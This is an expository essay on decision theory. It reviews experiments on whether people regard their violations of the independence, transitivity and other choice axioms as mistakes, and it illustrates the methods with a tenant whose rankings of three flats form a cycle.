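In May 1952, at a conference in Paris, Maurice Allais asked Leonard Savage to make two hypothetical choices, the pair that Gneezy and colleagues later used in Nairobi. According to Mongin (2019), in *The Allais paradox*, the smaller prize was 100 million French francs and the larger one 500 million. Savage took the certain 100 million in the first choice, rather than a gamble with a 1% chance of nothing. In the second, he took the 10% chance of 500 million over the 11% chance of 100 million. These answers conflict with the independence axiom, which expected utility theory requires and which Savage was defending in a version of his own. Suppose a person thinks lottery p is at least as good as lottery q. Independence requires her to keep that preference when someone mixes both, in the same proportion, with a third lottery r. In symbols, for every probability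 α strictly between 0 and 1,

p ≽ q if and only if αp + (1 − α)r ≽ αq + (1 − α)r.

The conflict is easier to see if we imagine drawing one of a hundred numbered tickets to decide the prize, shown here in millions of francs.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, certain prize | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| First choice, gamble | 0 | 500 | 100 |
| Second choice, 11% chance | 100 | 100 | 0 |
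| Second choice, 10% chance | 0 | 500 | 0 |

Within each choice, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever option a person takes, so only the first eleven tickets can matter. The two choices are identical for those tickets. Anyone who takes the certain prize in the first choice should therefore take the 11% chance in the second. Savage reasoned this way, changed his second answer, and wrote in 1954 that he had "corrected an error".

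Utilities give the same result. If u(x) is the utility of x million francs, choosing the certain prize implies

u(100) > 0.10u(500) + 0.89u(100) + 0.01u(0),

and subtracting 0.89u(100) from both sides leaves 0.11u(100) > 0.10u(500) + 0.01u(0). Choosing the 10% chance of 500 million implies

0.10u(500) + 0.90u(0) > 0.11u(100) + 0.89u(0),

and subtracting 0.89u(0) leaves exactly the opposite inequality.

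The argument shows that the two answers conflict, but not which one is wrong. Savage could also have removed the conflict by taking the gamble in the first choice, or he could have given up the axiom, as Allais thought he should. Allais held that a very prudent person can reasonably make both of Savage's original choices, because certainty is worth something in itself and only the first choice offers it. According to Mongin, Allais meant his problem as an argument about how rational people choose, and only later did economists treat it mainly as evidence about people's actual choices.

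### Early attempts to change people's minds

In 1968, Kenneth MacCrimmon tried the argument on 38 business people. They made choices like Allais's, then read two written answers that supposedly came from other participants. One defended choices that fit independence, and the other defended Allais's pattern by appealing to the value of certainty. Participants said which answer they accepted and why, repeated the process twice with small variations, and then discussed it with MacCrimmon in person. During these interviews, their views shifted towards independence. Mongin points out that participants may have thought MacCrimmon was trying to persuade them when he meant only to explain.

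In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky replaced the interview with a second round of choices. Their 29 participants chose, read an argument for the opposite position, and chose again. In the second round, 17 chose as Allais recommended. Slovic and Tversky then had new participants rate the two arguments before making any choices. This group tended to rate Allais's argument higher but mostly chose as independence requires. Participants' ratings of the arguments therefore did not reliably predict their choices, and it is unclear whether the ratings or the choices better represent their considered view.

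MacCrimmon and Stig Larsson found a similar mismatch in 1979 when they asked 19 people to score general rules from 0 to 10. Ten of them always chose as independence requires on problems like Allais's, yet on average they scored rules of that type lower than the rule of preferring certainty. Rules on both sides of the dispute averaged above 5, which suggests that people tend to agree with any rule that sounds sensible.

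These experiments were small, and Slovic and Tversky's choices were hypothetical. They left economists with the impression that many people break independence deliberately.

### Letting a rule choose

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) returned to the question with 110 participants, mostly students at Ohio State University, and paid them for every type of decision. The experiment tested transitivity and five other axioms:
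- **Independence:** mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery doesn't change which you choose.
- **Branch independence:** if two lotteries have a part in common, replacing it with the same new part in both doesn't change which you choose.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** if you choose lottery p from p, q and r, you also choose p when only p and q are available.
- **First-order stochastic dominance:** you choose p over q if, for every amount of money, p gives at least as good a chance as q of winning more than that amount.
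- **Consistency:** if you choose p over q once, you always do.

Participants first decided whether to adopt each axiom, which was shown as a diagram with coloured circles for the lotteries. If they adopted an axiom, it could determine one of their choices. For example, suppose a participant adopted transitivity and it was drawn for payment. She would choose between lotteries A and B and between B and C. If she picked A and then B, she would automatically get A rather than C. If she had not adopted transitivity, she would choose between A and C herself. Participants didn't know which lotteries would come up, so they had a reason to adopt only rules they trusted in general.

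Nielsen and Rehbeck also showed participants the opposite of each axiom, to find out whether people would adopt any rule a researcher showed them. The opposite of transitivity requires someone who chooses A over B and B over C to choose C over A. They added six meaningless rules to make the pairs of opposites less obvious. Between 82% and 90% of participants adopted each axiom, while between 5% and 15% adopted each opposite.

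The participants then answered 33 questions about lotteries, taken from earlier research in which people had often broken the axioms. Adopting an axiom did not help them follow it. They broke axioms they had adopted in 30% of the relevant cases and axioms they had not adopted in 24%. This difference could be due to chance.

In the last stage, participants saw each conflict between a rule they had adopted and their choices. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or do nothing, and each decision on the screen could count for payment. The researchers recorded 468 conflicts with the axioms and 124 with the opposite rules.

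| | Axioms | Opposite rules |
|---|---|---|
| Changed the choices to fit the rule | 47% | 20% |
| Dropped the rule | 13% | 35% |
| Left the conflict standing | 37% | 33% |
| Made some other change | 3% | 11% |

When people resolved a conflict between their choices and an axiom, they changed their choices nearly four times as often as they dropped the axiom. When the conflict was with one of the opposite rules, they dropped the rule more often than they changed their choices. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many violations of the axioms are mistakes by people's own standards, though they warn against extending this to all violations.

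The conflicts that people left unresolved are harder to interpret. Some people may have grown tired of reviewing them. People left 31% of conflicts unresolved the first time they saw one for a given axiom and 40% the last time, a difference that could be due to chance. In another version of the experiment, where people had more conflicts to review, the share rose from 33% to 65%. Other people may have thought that a rule was good in general but still wanted an exception in a particular case.

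### Which axioms people revise towards

The overall figure of 47% averages over large differences between the axioms. Dominance accounts for 194 of the 468 conflicts, because Nielsen and Rehbeck asked several questions about it and people broke it often. If we weight the six axioms equally, the share rises to 57%.

| Rule | Changed choices to fit the rule | Changed choices to fit its opposite |
|---|---|---|
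| Consistency | 79% of 52 | 43% of 7 |
| Irrelevant alternatives | 78% of 63 | 14% of 42 |
| Transitivity | 66% of 41 | 0% of 22 |
| Branch independence | 55% of 22 | 25% of 8 |
| Independence | 34% of 96 | 24% of 29 |
| Dominance | 29% of 194 | 44% of 16 |

In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalysed these data, weighting participants more equally and allowing for the dependence between each person's answers. Overall, people still changed their choices more often to fit an axiom than to fit its opposite. When each axiom was considered separately, the difference was reliable only for transitivity and the independence of irrelevant alternatives. This isn't strong evidence that there was no difference for the other four. For example, there were only seven conflicts for the opposite of consistency, so even a large difference could easily have gone undetected.

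The evidence on independence is clearer, because Nielsen and Rehbeck repeated that part of the experiment online with 500 people. Participants who broke independence after adopting it changed their choices to fit it in 31% of cases, and those who had adopted its opposite changed their choices to fit that equally often. The changes are therefore no evidence that people had recognised a mistake.

Bayle and colleagues then ran their own experiment on the independence of irrelevant alternatives, with 451 online participants. Those who had adopted the axiom and broken it corrected 21% of their violations on average, compared with 7% for those who had adopted and broken its opposite. The original laboratory result was in the same direction, but the rates were much higher, at 71% and 17%. Adopting a rule was also much weaker evidence online that someone agreed with it. 78% adopted the axiom and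 51% adopted its opposite, so at least 29% must have adopted both.

Transitivity is the axiom that matters most for the tenant, and it has one of the highest correction rates. But Bayle and colleagues note that in two of the three transitivity problems, one lottery was clearly better than the others in both average payoff and risk. People who gave circular answers to those problems were probably not paying attention and would easily have spotted the error on a second look. The tenant's choice between space and a short journey is much harder, so she may be less willing to call any of her answers a mistake.

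### Violations that people keep

Some people may have a reason for a cycle. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (Herweg, Hippel and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with three lotteries that depend on the same random draw. The table shows the payoffs in euros.

| | 40% chance | 30% chance | 30% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery X | 24 | 5 | 5 |
| Lottery Y | 14 | 14 | 3 |
| Lottery Z | 9 | 9 | 9 |

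Someone who hates regret may choose Y over X, because with X she could end up with 5 euros when she might have had 14. She may choose Z over Y so that she never gets 3 when she might have had 9. But she may choose X over Z, because with Z she could get 9 when she might have had 24. When Loomes, Starmer and Sugden offered 100 people lotteries like these in 1991, 21% chose in this cycle. People disagree about whether avoiding regret is a good reason for a choice, but someone who thinks it is would keep her answers after seeing that they conflict.

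Herweg and colleagues thought Nielsen and Rehbeck had made the axioms look too attractive, partly by presenting them alongside absurd rules. They left out the absurd rules, called the axioms "choice assistants", and displayed the lotteries so that participants could see which payoffs they might regret missing. They tested transitivity, dominance, branch independence and a stricter form of consistency. The 237 participants, students in Bonn, reviewed all their choices for each axiom, including choices that had not broken it.

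The researchers called a violation a mistake if the person eventually adopted the axiom and changed her choices to satisfy it. They called it intentional if she did not adopt the axiom in the end and still violated it. About a quarter of the 948 pairs of a person and an axiom fell into one of these two groups, and 70% of those were intentional. For transitivity, the share was 73%. Most of the other pairs involved no violation, and 16% were too ambiguous to classify.

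Visible regret did not explain the intentional violations of transitivity. When another 112 participants saw the lotteries in Nielsen and Rehbeck's format, which doesn't show which payoffs go together, 83% of the interpretable violations were still intentional.

The choice of whom to count made a much bigger difference. Nielsen and Rehbeck offered revisions only to people who had adopted an axiom at the start. When Herweg and colleagues restricted their data in the same way, the intentional share fell by about 30 percentage points for each axiom, to 43% for transitivity. Each approach has a bias. Nielsen and Rehbeck leave out people who reject an axiom from the start, who are the most likely to break it on purpose. Herweg and colleagues include people who may only have wanted to make their own choices. In about 70% of the violations they call intentional, the person had declined the axiom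 both at the start and at the end. Somebody who accepts transitivity but expects to follow it without help has no reason to hand over her choice. If she then doesn't revise her answers, she counts as having rejected the axiom.

The economists Humphrey and Kruse found similar persistence on Allais's problem using a different design. In 2024 they repeated Slovic and Tversky's experiment with 147 people and real payments. As before, everyone read an argument against the choices they had made. Sixty people broke independence before reading the arguments, and 61 did afterwards. But many people switched, with 32 giving up their violation after reading Savage's argument and 33 beginning to break independence after reading Allais's. Before the arguments, people had broken independence about equally often in both directions, but afterwards 50 of the 61 made Allais's choices. Most people who had broken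 it the other way, for which nobody offers a justification, gave up that pattern. Herweg and colleagues report that Humphrey and Kruse found in another study in 2025 that people again often maintained their violations.

So 53% of the people who had broken independence in Humphrey and Kruse's experiment accepted Savage's argument, compared with the 34% who changed their choices in Nielsen and Rehbeck's laboratory. Much of the apparent disagreement between the two studies comes from participants whose choices already fitted an axiom. Nielsen and Rehbeck gave these people no reason to reconsider, whereas Humphrey and Kruse gave them Allais's argument, and more than a third accepted it.

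Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball used another method in a survey about investing for retirement. They described the same decisions in different ways, for example by setting out the risks in stages or combining them into a single set of probabilities. They then showed people where their answers differed and let them revise, without stating an axiom. On average, these people also revised towards what the axioms require. This is less surprising than it would be for Allais's problem, because two descriptions of the same investment give people little reason to choose differently. In Allais's problem, people can point to a real difference between the choices, since only one of them offers certainty.

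### Pressure, tidiness and misunderstanding

People may revise their answers because they think the researcher wants them to. Nielsen and Rehbeck argue that their participants were not just trying to please the researcher, since few adopted the absurd rules. But an obviously bad rule is easy to reject, and a person could reject it and still feel that she ought to accept a sensible one. Benjamin and colleagues objected that the design pressured people to endorse the axioms but not to reject them.

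Humphrey and Kruse's results give some evidence that people didn't just obey whatever argument they read. If they had, both arguments should have been equally successful, but Savage's persuaded 53% of its readers and Allais's persuaded 36%. Kruse also found in a separate experiment that people were as likely to switch when they read both arguments as when they read only the one against their choice. But the difference between 53% and 36% might not be due entirely to the arguments, because people who had broken independence may have been choosing more erratically to begin with, and so been more likely to change their answers without any argument.

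It is harder to rule out that people revised their choices just to be tidy. In the laboratory, people changed their choices to fit an absurd rule in 20% of conflicts, and they can't plausibly have done so because they realised their original choices were mistakes. Nielsen and Rehbeck's online experiment also suggests that tidiness played a part. Participants who did worse than average on a test of careful reasoning changed their choices to fit the independence axiom about twice as often as they dropped it (36% against 17%). Those who did better than average were about equally likely to do either (27% against 30%). People who changed their choices made their first click after 28 seconds, compared with 41 seconds for people who dropped the axiom. If people revised their choices mainly because they had thought the problem through, we would expect the opposite.

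Nielsen and Rehbeck suggest that some people use an axiom to settle choices they find difficult. One participant wrote that the choices that broke the axiom had troubled her most, and that she had changed them all to follow it. This doesn't show that her first answers were mistakes, though it may be a sensible way to decide. She may have had no preference between the lotteries and welcomed any reason to pick one. The tenant could remove her cycle in the same way without being able to compare the flats.

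People who keep their answers may not have understood the conflict. Dominance was the most popular of Nielsen and Rehbeck's axioms, yet 85% of those who adopted it broke it at least once, and people left 49% of these conflicts unresolved. It is hard to believe that so many knowingly preferred the worse lottery. In Herweg and colleagues' main experiment, 52% of participants broke dominance at least once, but none of the 112 who saw the same lotteries in the simpler format did. Many in the main experiment probably failed to see that one lottery was better, although the simpler format also hid the payoffs people might regret missing.

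Bayle and colleagues think that difficulty may explain why people correct some violations and not others. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, people revised least often for independence, branch independence and dominance, which all involved mixtures of lotteries. Bayle and colleagues also suggest that people who keep breaking independence reject it, but this fits the data less well. In the laboratory, people who had adopted independence and broken it left the conflict unresolved 47% of the time and dropped the axiom only 16% of the time. Someone who understood the axiom and disagreed with it would presumably have dropped it.

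### Running the test fairly

Before showing the tenant her cycle, the investigator should find out whether she understands and accepts transitivity. A good check is to ask her to apply the rule to an unrelated case, such as how she should rank the first and third of three restaurants if she prefers the first to the second and the second to the third. The investigator can also ask whether she accepts the opposite rule. If she accepts both, as many of Bayle and colleagues' participants did, her agreement with transitivity is little evidence that she endorses it.

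The investigator should then show her the three answers about the flats together with some of her answers that don't conflict. Otherwise she can infer from being asked to review them that something is wrong. She should also see a short argument for changing her answers, such as that a letting agent might profit from her cycle, and one for keeping them, such as that different comparisons can reasonably bring out different considerations. Keeping her answers should take as much effort as changing them, so that she doesn't choose either option just because she is tired. She should also be able to say that she can't compare two of the flats, since someone who has to replace one forced choice with another may remove the cycle by guessing.

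If there are many tenants, the investigator can ask a randomly chosen group to answer the questions again without mentioning any conflict. Some cycles will disappear by chance. If 30% disappear in this group and 50% disappear among tenants who saw the conflict, seeing it accounts for only 20 of those 50 percentage points. None of the experiments on Allais's problem described above included such a group, so we don't know how many of their participants would have changed their answers anyway.

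Mongin recommends ending with new choices that raise the same issue, rather than repeating the old ones. A tenant who changed her answer because she understood the problem should avoid a similar cycle among three other flats, but one who changed it only to make her answers consistent may well produce another.

Which answer she changes also matters, because one correction ranks A+ first and another ranks B first. If she says she counted the travel pass twice and makes the same correction a week later, her original choice of B over A+ was probably a mistake. If she ranks A+ first one week and B first the next, her corrected answers are consistent each time but don't show which flat she prefers.

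## Finding mistakes that people do not notice

Showing people their conflicting answers helps only if they can see what went wrong. If the tenant counted her travel pass twice because she misread the price list, she may well misread it again when she reviews her answer, and tell the investigator that she meant to choose B. Many of Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants kept a clearly worse lottery even after seeing the conflict.

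An investigator can avoid relying on the tenant's verdict by asking questions with a known right answer. The investigator can check how she adds up the costs of a flat, for example, though nobody else can say whether she should prefer space to a short journey. If A+ costs 900 euros a month and a travel pass costs 80, the total is 980 euros. If she says living there would cost 1,060 euros, she has made a mistake, whatever she thinks of commuting.

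Most questions about preferences have no right answer, so researchers have designed problems that closely resemble them but do have a right answer. If people behave the same way on both, and their behaviour is plainly an error on the designed problems, it may also be an error on the questions about preferences.

### Valuing lotteries that contain no risk

In *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, Oprea (2024) used this method to study attitudes to risk. In one task, people saw 100 boxes, 10 containing $25 and 90 containing nothing. In the lottery version, the computer would open one box at random and pay them what was inside, so they had a 10% chance of $25. In the other version, which Oprea calls a mirror, it would open all the boxes and pay them the total divided by 100, so they were certain to get $2.50. People valued each version by choosing between it and a list of sure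 amounts that rose in steps of a dollar.

The values people give to lotteries usually differ from the average payoff in the following way.

| | 10% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Winning $25 | Value it at more than $2.50 | Value it at less than $22.50 |
| Losing $25 | Would pay more than $2.50 to avoid it | Would pay less than $22.50 to avoid it |

Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, attributes this pattern to probability weighting, in which people act as if small chances were larger than they are and large chances smaller. The theory also includes loss aversion, a tendency to give losses more weight than gains, which might lead someone to refuse an even chance of winning $15 or losing $10.

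Neither tendency should affect the value of a mirror, because a mirror pays a fixed amount. Someone who values a guaranteed $2.50 at $6 is making a mistake, however much she likes gambling. But among the 184 participants in the main experiment, the pattern in the table was about 97% as strong for mirrors as for lotteries, and loss aversion was about 80% as strong. People who showed these patterns more strongly with lotteries also tended to show them more strongly with mirrors (r = 0.62). Only 14% showed them with lotteries but not with mirrors.

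Oprea infers that much of what economists have taken for attitudes to risk comes from the difficulty of valuing complex options. Arithmetic doesn't seem to be the main obstacle, since the results hardly changed when he used four boxes instead of 100. He suggests that many people save effort by making a rough guess. Those who decided quickly, answered repeated questions inconsistently or did badly on a reasoning test showed the patterns more strongly. He claims only that the values people put on lotteries are an unreliable guide to their real preferences about risk, not that they have no such preferences.

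### Whether people understood the task

Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu reanalysed Oprea's data in 2025, and Simonsohn described the results on the blog Data Colada. Participants answered four comprehension questions about a lottery and four about a mirror, and 75% made at least one error. Among the other 25%, the median values for mirrors were at or close to the correct amounts, while those for lotteries followed prospect theory. Banki and colleagues conclude that Oprea's result came from confusion. Some participants probably thought the mirrors were lotteries, and others may have answered almost at random. In Oprea's experiments, 21% of people gave incoherent answers, such as valuing 10% of $25 more than 90% of $25, compared with about 3% in earlier studies.

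Random answers can look like probability weighting. Suppose ten people value the mirror that pays $2.50. Eight answer correctly, and the other two guess $9 and $16. The average is $4.50, as if people had overweighted a small chance, but the median is still $2.50. If the mirror pays $22.50 and those two make the same guesses, the average is $20.50, as if people had underweighted a large chance.

Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, answers that his critics made the effect disappear by switching from means to medians. In every task, the mean values that the same 25% of participants gave the mirrors still differed from the correct amounts in the direction prospect theory predicts. About three quarters of their errors were in that direction, and the participants who made larger errors with mirrors still showed the patterns more strongly with lotteries.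 He also objects to using the comprehension questions as a test, because he included them to teach people the rules. Participants had to correct each error before continuing, and the error rate had fallen by more than half by the last question about mirrors.

The means and medians are compatible, as in the example with ten people, because most participants who made no comprehension errors valued the mirrors correctly, while a minority made errors large enough to shift the average. We can learn little about how people were thinking from the direction of those errors, since someone who picks an amount at random between nothing and $25 will overvalue something worth $2.50 nine times out of ten. Oprea largely accepts this point, but counts such guesses among the mental shortcuts he wanted to study, whereas Banki and colleagues call them measurement error. It matters more whether people guessed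 as often in earlier, simpler experiments, and the low rate of incoherent answers in those experiments suggests that they didn't.

### Testing the result with simple choices

If people choose between two options instead of naming a value, random answers move the results towards an even split, so they can't produce the whole pattern in the table. In experiments of this type, Wu found large differences between choices involving lotteries and choices involving mirrors, while Ferdinand Vieider found almost none.

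Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) investigated the reason in *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, using experiments with more than 4,000 people. In a typical choice, people could take a sure amount or a 50% chance of $30. The sure amount was either $14 or $16, a dollar below or above the lottery's average payoff, so someone who cared only about the average would take the sure amount half the time. In the riskless version, both options paid fixed amounts, but one appeared as a formula, such as 0.5 × $30. Some participants described the possible payoffs of each option before choosing, which encouraged them to look carefully and showed whether they had understood.

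| | Took the sure amount over a lottery | Took the stated amount over a formula |
|---|---|---|
| Chose without describing the options first | 76% | 64% |
| Described the options first | 74% | 55% |

When people described the options first, they were just as cautious about real lotteries, but much of their apparent caution about formulas disappeared. What remained came mostly from people who had misread the formula as a lottery. These people took the stated amount 71% of the time, compared with 53% for everyone else. In a version closer to Oprea's, with a reminder that the task involved no risk, people chose the stated amount over the formula 53% of the time, but still took the sure amount over a real lottery 76% of the time.

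Oprea suggested that comprehension errors mainly identify people who make little effort and therefore take the same shortcuts with lotteries as with mirrors. If so, people without these errors should have been less cautious about real lotteries. But they were slightly more cautious, taking the sure amount 81% of the time, compared with 75% for people with errors.

In these experiments, lotteries and riskless options seemed alike mainly because some people thought both were risky. They were mistaken about the riskless options, but this doesn't show that caution about real lotteries is also a mistake. However, Bernheim and colleagues studied choices, not valuations, so confusion may not explain all of Oprea's results.

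### Whether the conclusion would follow

Wakker (2025), in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, accepts that people can show the same patterns when there is no risk, but rejects Oprea's conclusion from this. Kahneman and Tversky had based prospect theory on general principles of perception. For example, people notice changes in temperature or brightness more than the levels themselves, and Kahneman and Tversky expected the same of money and health. They also said that the patterns would lead people to make choices that nobody could defend as rational. Wakker argues that finding the patterns in riskless problems therefore supports prospect theory.

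Part of this disagreement is about the word "preference". Oprea uses it for the ranking that matters for a person's welfare, while economists often use it for whatever ranking fits her choices. Wakker thinks it is old news that probability weighting is not a preference in Oprea's sense. It is still a preference about risk in the usual sense, even if people's riskless choices have the same cause. Oprea agrees that the idea is old and presents his experiment as new evidence for it.

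Oprea's experiment shows that people can badly misjudge the value of a sure payment when its description is complicated. Risk preferences can't justify this, because a sure payment involves no risk. The experiment doesn't show how much of people's behaviour towards real lotteries is a mistake.

### Knowing that an answer may be wrong

People are often partly aware that their answers are unreliable. The economists Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber call a person's doubt about which option is best for her, given her own preferences, "cognitive uncertainty". In *A Note on "When Are Decisions Improvable?"* (2026), they admit that they could not say exactly what sure amount would be as good as a 75% chance of $80. To measure this doubt, they ask people after each choice how certain they are, in percent, that it was their best decision. People must first show that they understand the question, which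 is not about their chance of winning.

People who are less certain usually respond less to the facts. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of winning $80 rises from 10% to 90%. A confident person might raise her price from $8 to $70, and an unsure one only from $25 to $55. The unsure person's prices look like strong probability weighting, but she may be staying near the middle only because she doesn't trust her calculations. In Oprea's experiment, people who thought they had probably chosen badly showed the patterns of prospect theory more strongly, with both lotteries and mirrors.

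People can partly notice a mistake. The tenant might be only 60% sure that she prefers B to A+ and still not realise that she counted the travel pass twice. Her doubt would give the investigator a reason to check that answer, but it wouldn't show what was wrong with it or which flat she should have chosen.

High confidence doesn't rule out a mistake. Enke and Graeber mention that in some tasks, people who were certain were often wrong, while very uncertain people were right. They don't recommend cognitive uncertainty as a general test for mistakes, and say that some of their earlier work should have been clearer about this.

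People can also have low confidence for reasons other than a suspected mistake. Bernheim and colleagues asked 600 people to rate eight possible reasons for their doubts. For choices between lotteries, the top-rated reason implied a possible bad choice in only 22% of cases, for example because the person had misunderstood an option or used a poor shortcut. In half of cases, the top-rated reason was that she couldn't know what the option would pay. With the question that Enke and his colleagues use, reasons that implied a possible bad choice came top more often, but still in only 38% of cases.

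Enke and Graeber reply that risk can make it hard to know which option is best. They repeated the survey with 206 people and added a follow-up question. In 74% of the cases where not knowing the payoff was the main reason, people said that this had made them unsure which option to choose, not just what they would receive. This is a good answer to the objection that people misunderstood the question. But someone can be unsure which option to choose because she has no preference between them, or because they are almost equally good. Low confidence therefore doesn't show whether two flats are incomparable or someone has made a mistake about them.

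### Predicting where errors are likely

In *Quantifying Lottery Choice Complexity*, Enke and Shubatt (2023) tried to predict errors from the options themselves. They gave 1,148 people a total of 2,220 problems and asked which lottery would pay the most on average if a computer ran it many times. People could win $10 only by giving the right answer, so their attitudes to risk were irrelevant. The average error rate was 27%, but people expected to be wrong only 18% of the time. People were less certain about problems that produced more errors (r = 0.49), so they had some idea which problems were hard.

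Enke and Shubatt then built an index that predicts the error rate from features such as the number of possible payoffs and whether the lotteries involve losses. The most important feature is what they call excess dissimilarity. If F and G are the cumulative distribution functions of two lotteries, which give the probability of receiving x or less, it equals

∫ |F(x) − G(x)| dx − |difference in average payoff|.

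The integral measures how far apart the lotteries are when we compare their worst outcomes, then their next worst, and so on. For example, compare a sure $10 with an even chance of nothing or $22. The lottery pays $10 less in its worse half and $12 more in its better half, an average gap of $11. The average payoffs differ by $1, so the excess dissimilarity is 10. Between a sure $10 and a sure $11, the gap and the difference in average payoff are both $1, so the excess dissimilarity is zero. The better option is $1 better on average in both problems, but it is much easier to find in the second.

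Enke and Shubatt applied the index to a million ordinary choices across about 11,000 problems, most of them from an earlier study. People changed their answers to repeated questions more often when the index was higher (r = 0.56). The share of inconsistent answers was more than 33 percentage points higher for the most complex problems than for the simplest. The index also explained inconsistency better than an estimate of how close the two options were in value.

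Noise pushes choices towards an even split, so complexity can also make people look more or less cautious than they are. Suppose a lottery is slightly better than a safer option. If complexity lowers the share who choose the lottery from 90% to 60%, people will seem to dislike risk. They will seem to like risk if the lottery is slightly worse and complexity raises that share from 10% to 40%.

The index relies on the assumption that whatever makes it hard to find the lottery with the highest average payoff also makes it hard to find the one a person prefers. In support of this, Enke and Shubatt found that the index also predicted how uncertain people were about ordinary choices. But people are also most likely to find options incomparable when the options have opposite strengths, as flats A and B do. If the tenant wavers between them, she may be failing to find the flat she prefers, or she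 may not prefer either. An investigator can therefore use an index of this kind to decide which answers to check, but not to tell which are mistakes.

### Three methods that disagree

Bernheim and colleagues compared three ways of finding bad choices on the same kind of decision. They call a choice "improvable" if someone who had the chooser's information, fully knew the chooser's aims and reasoned perfectly would choose differently. They avoid the word "mistake" because a shortcut that saves effort can be sensible even when it leads to a worse option.

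The table shows what each method implies about people's tendency to take a sure amount over a lottery.

| Method | How often people took the sure amount | Choice that looks improvable |
|---|---|---|
| Check whether people understood the options | 75% if they did, 67% if they didn't | Neither in particular |
| Ask how confident they were | 43% if confidence was below 50 out of 100, 78% otherwise | Taking the lottery |
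| Compare with riskless problems | 76% with lotteries, 64% with formulas | Taking the sure amount |

Using confidence alone to identify mistakes suggests that people take too many risks, while using riskless problems alone suggests that they take too few. The methods also disagreed about the Allais-type inconsistency in the same experiments. Bernheim and colleagues used a version in which someone takes $14 for sure over a 50% chance of $30, but a 10% chance of $30 over a 20% chance of $14. Comparison with riskless problems made this pattern look like an error, but it was more common among confident people and those who had understood the options.

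Checking people's understanding seems the most reliable of the three methods, but it misses some errors. In the riskless problems, where the right answer was the larger amount, people who had described both options correctly chose it 97% of the time, compared with 65% for people who had made an error in the description. About a quarter of the wrong choices came from people whose descriptions were correct. These people tended to avoid options that required a calculation, perhaps because they didn't trust their arithmetic.

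Bernheim and colleagues think that wrongly saying a good choice could be improved is worse than overlooking a bad one, especially if a government might use that judgement to justify overriding people's decisions. That is a good reason to start with factual questions. If the tenant can state the rent, travel cost and journey time for each flat, the investigator has ruled out several mistakes without assuming anything about what she ought to want. If she gets a cost wrong, the investigator should correct it and ask her to choose again, since she might have chosen the same flat anyway.

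### Whether there is a consistent chooser underneath

In *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016), Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden object to how economists use the idea of a mistake. Many economists try to remove the effects of biases from people's choices and treat what is left as their true preferences. Wakker defends this practice. In 2001, he and two colleagues used prospect theory to estimate how people distort probabilities and exaggerate losses, then corrected for both to find people's "true tastes".

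Infante and his co-authors argue that this approach treats each person as a perfectly rational agent, with complete and consistent preferences, trapped inside a psychological shell that causes every inconsistency. But there is no psychological evidence that such an agent exists. People choose using attention, memory, feeling and habit, and there is no reason to expect that removing the influences economists dislike would reveal consistent preferences.

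Suppose the tenant's choices between A and B depend on whether she reads the journey time or the floor area first. She has read the same facts each time and made no error of reasoning. To call one choice a mistake, we would have to assume that she has a preference between the flats that doesn't depend on the order, and we see no sign of one in her answers. Asking what she would choose if she reasoned perfectly doesn't help, because she might still be attracted to whatever she read first.

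The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied that economists can correct people's choices for errors without believing in an inner rational agent. This seems right for errors about facts. We can see that the tenant got the cost of A+ wrong without knowing her complete ranking. We can also see that her choice is a poor guide to what she wants if it depended on that cost. In a riskless problem, we need to assume only that people prefer more money to less.

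Bernheim and colleagues' approach avoids much of the objection in a similar way. They doubt that anyone could prove a person's aims wrong if she understood all the consequences of her choice. For example, an investigator can show that someone drinks too many sugary drinks because she doesn't know the health risks. But if she knows the risks and still thinks the pleasure is worth it, no further fact can show that she is mistaken. Their definition of an improvable choice still assumes that a person's aims can settle the choice, which may not be true of the tenant's choice between A and B.

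A choice can be called a mistake if the person would not stick to it after understanding what it implies. This standard also assumes much less than that she has an inner rational agent, because she could respond clearly to an explanation of one choice without having a ranking of many other options. The objection still applies if her response depends on how the investigator explains the problem, so the investigator should explain it in two different ways and check whether she makes the same correction both times.

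The objection is stronger against Wakker's method, because correcting choices for probability weighting assumes that a person's true preferences obey expected utility theory. Someone who agrees with Allais that certainty can be worth a lower expected payoff would say that the correction removes part of what she wants. Even correcting a factual mistake may not reveal a ranking. Once the tenant knows that A+ would cost her 980 euros a month and not 1,060, she may stop choosing B over it but still have no preference between them.

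## Telling the three explanations apart and using the answers

To find out why the tenant prefers A+ to A, A to B and B to A+, an investigator can repeat the questions, change their wording, let her say that she can't rank two flats, and show her the conflict. Each check can give the same result under two different explanations, so the investigator has to consider all four results together.

| Check | She can't compare the flats | Her preferences change | She makes a mistake |
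|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the questions | She always picks A+ over A but wavers whenever B is an option | Her answers agree within a session and shift between sessions | A slip disappears, but a misunderstanding produces the same answer again |
| Change the wording | No effect, or an effect only on the questions about B | Her answers follow the wording, if the wording is what changes them | Her answer changes once the wording makes the misread fact plain |
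| Allow "I can't rank these" | She says it about B and either large flat, but not about A+ and A | She states a preference each time | She states a preference each time |
| Point out the conflict | She says she only picked because she had to, or corrects a different answer each time | She stands by her latest answer and says she used to feel differently | She names the error and makes the same correction later |

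### One respondent, four checks

Suppose a tenant called Marta has given these three answers. Over four days, the investigator asks her each question 20 times, with unrelated questions in between. She picks A+ over A all 20 times, A over B 11 times, and A+ over B 12 times.

Slips are a poor explanation for this. If Marta really preferred A+ to B and slipped 10% of the time, the chance that she would pick B exactly 8 times in 20 is about 1 in 2,800. If she chose by tossing a coin, the chance would be about 1 in 8. Indifference between A and B doesn't fit, because she would then pick A+ over B nearly every time. Her answers don't drift either. On the four days, she picks A over B 3, 2, 3 and 3 times out of five, and A+ over B 3, 3, 2 and 4 times.

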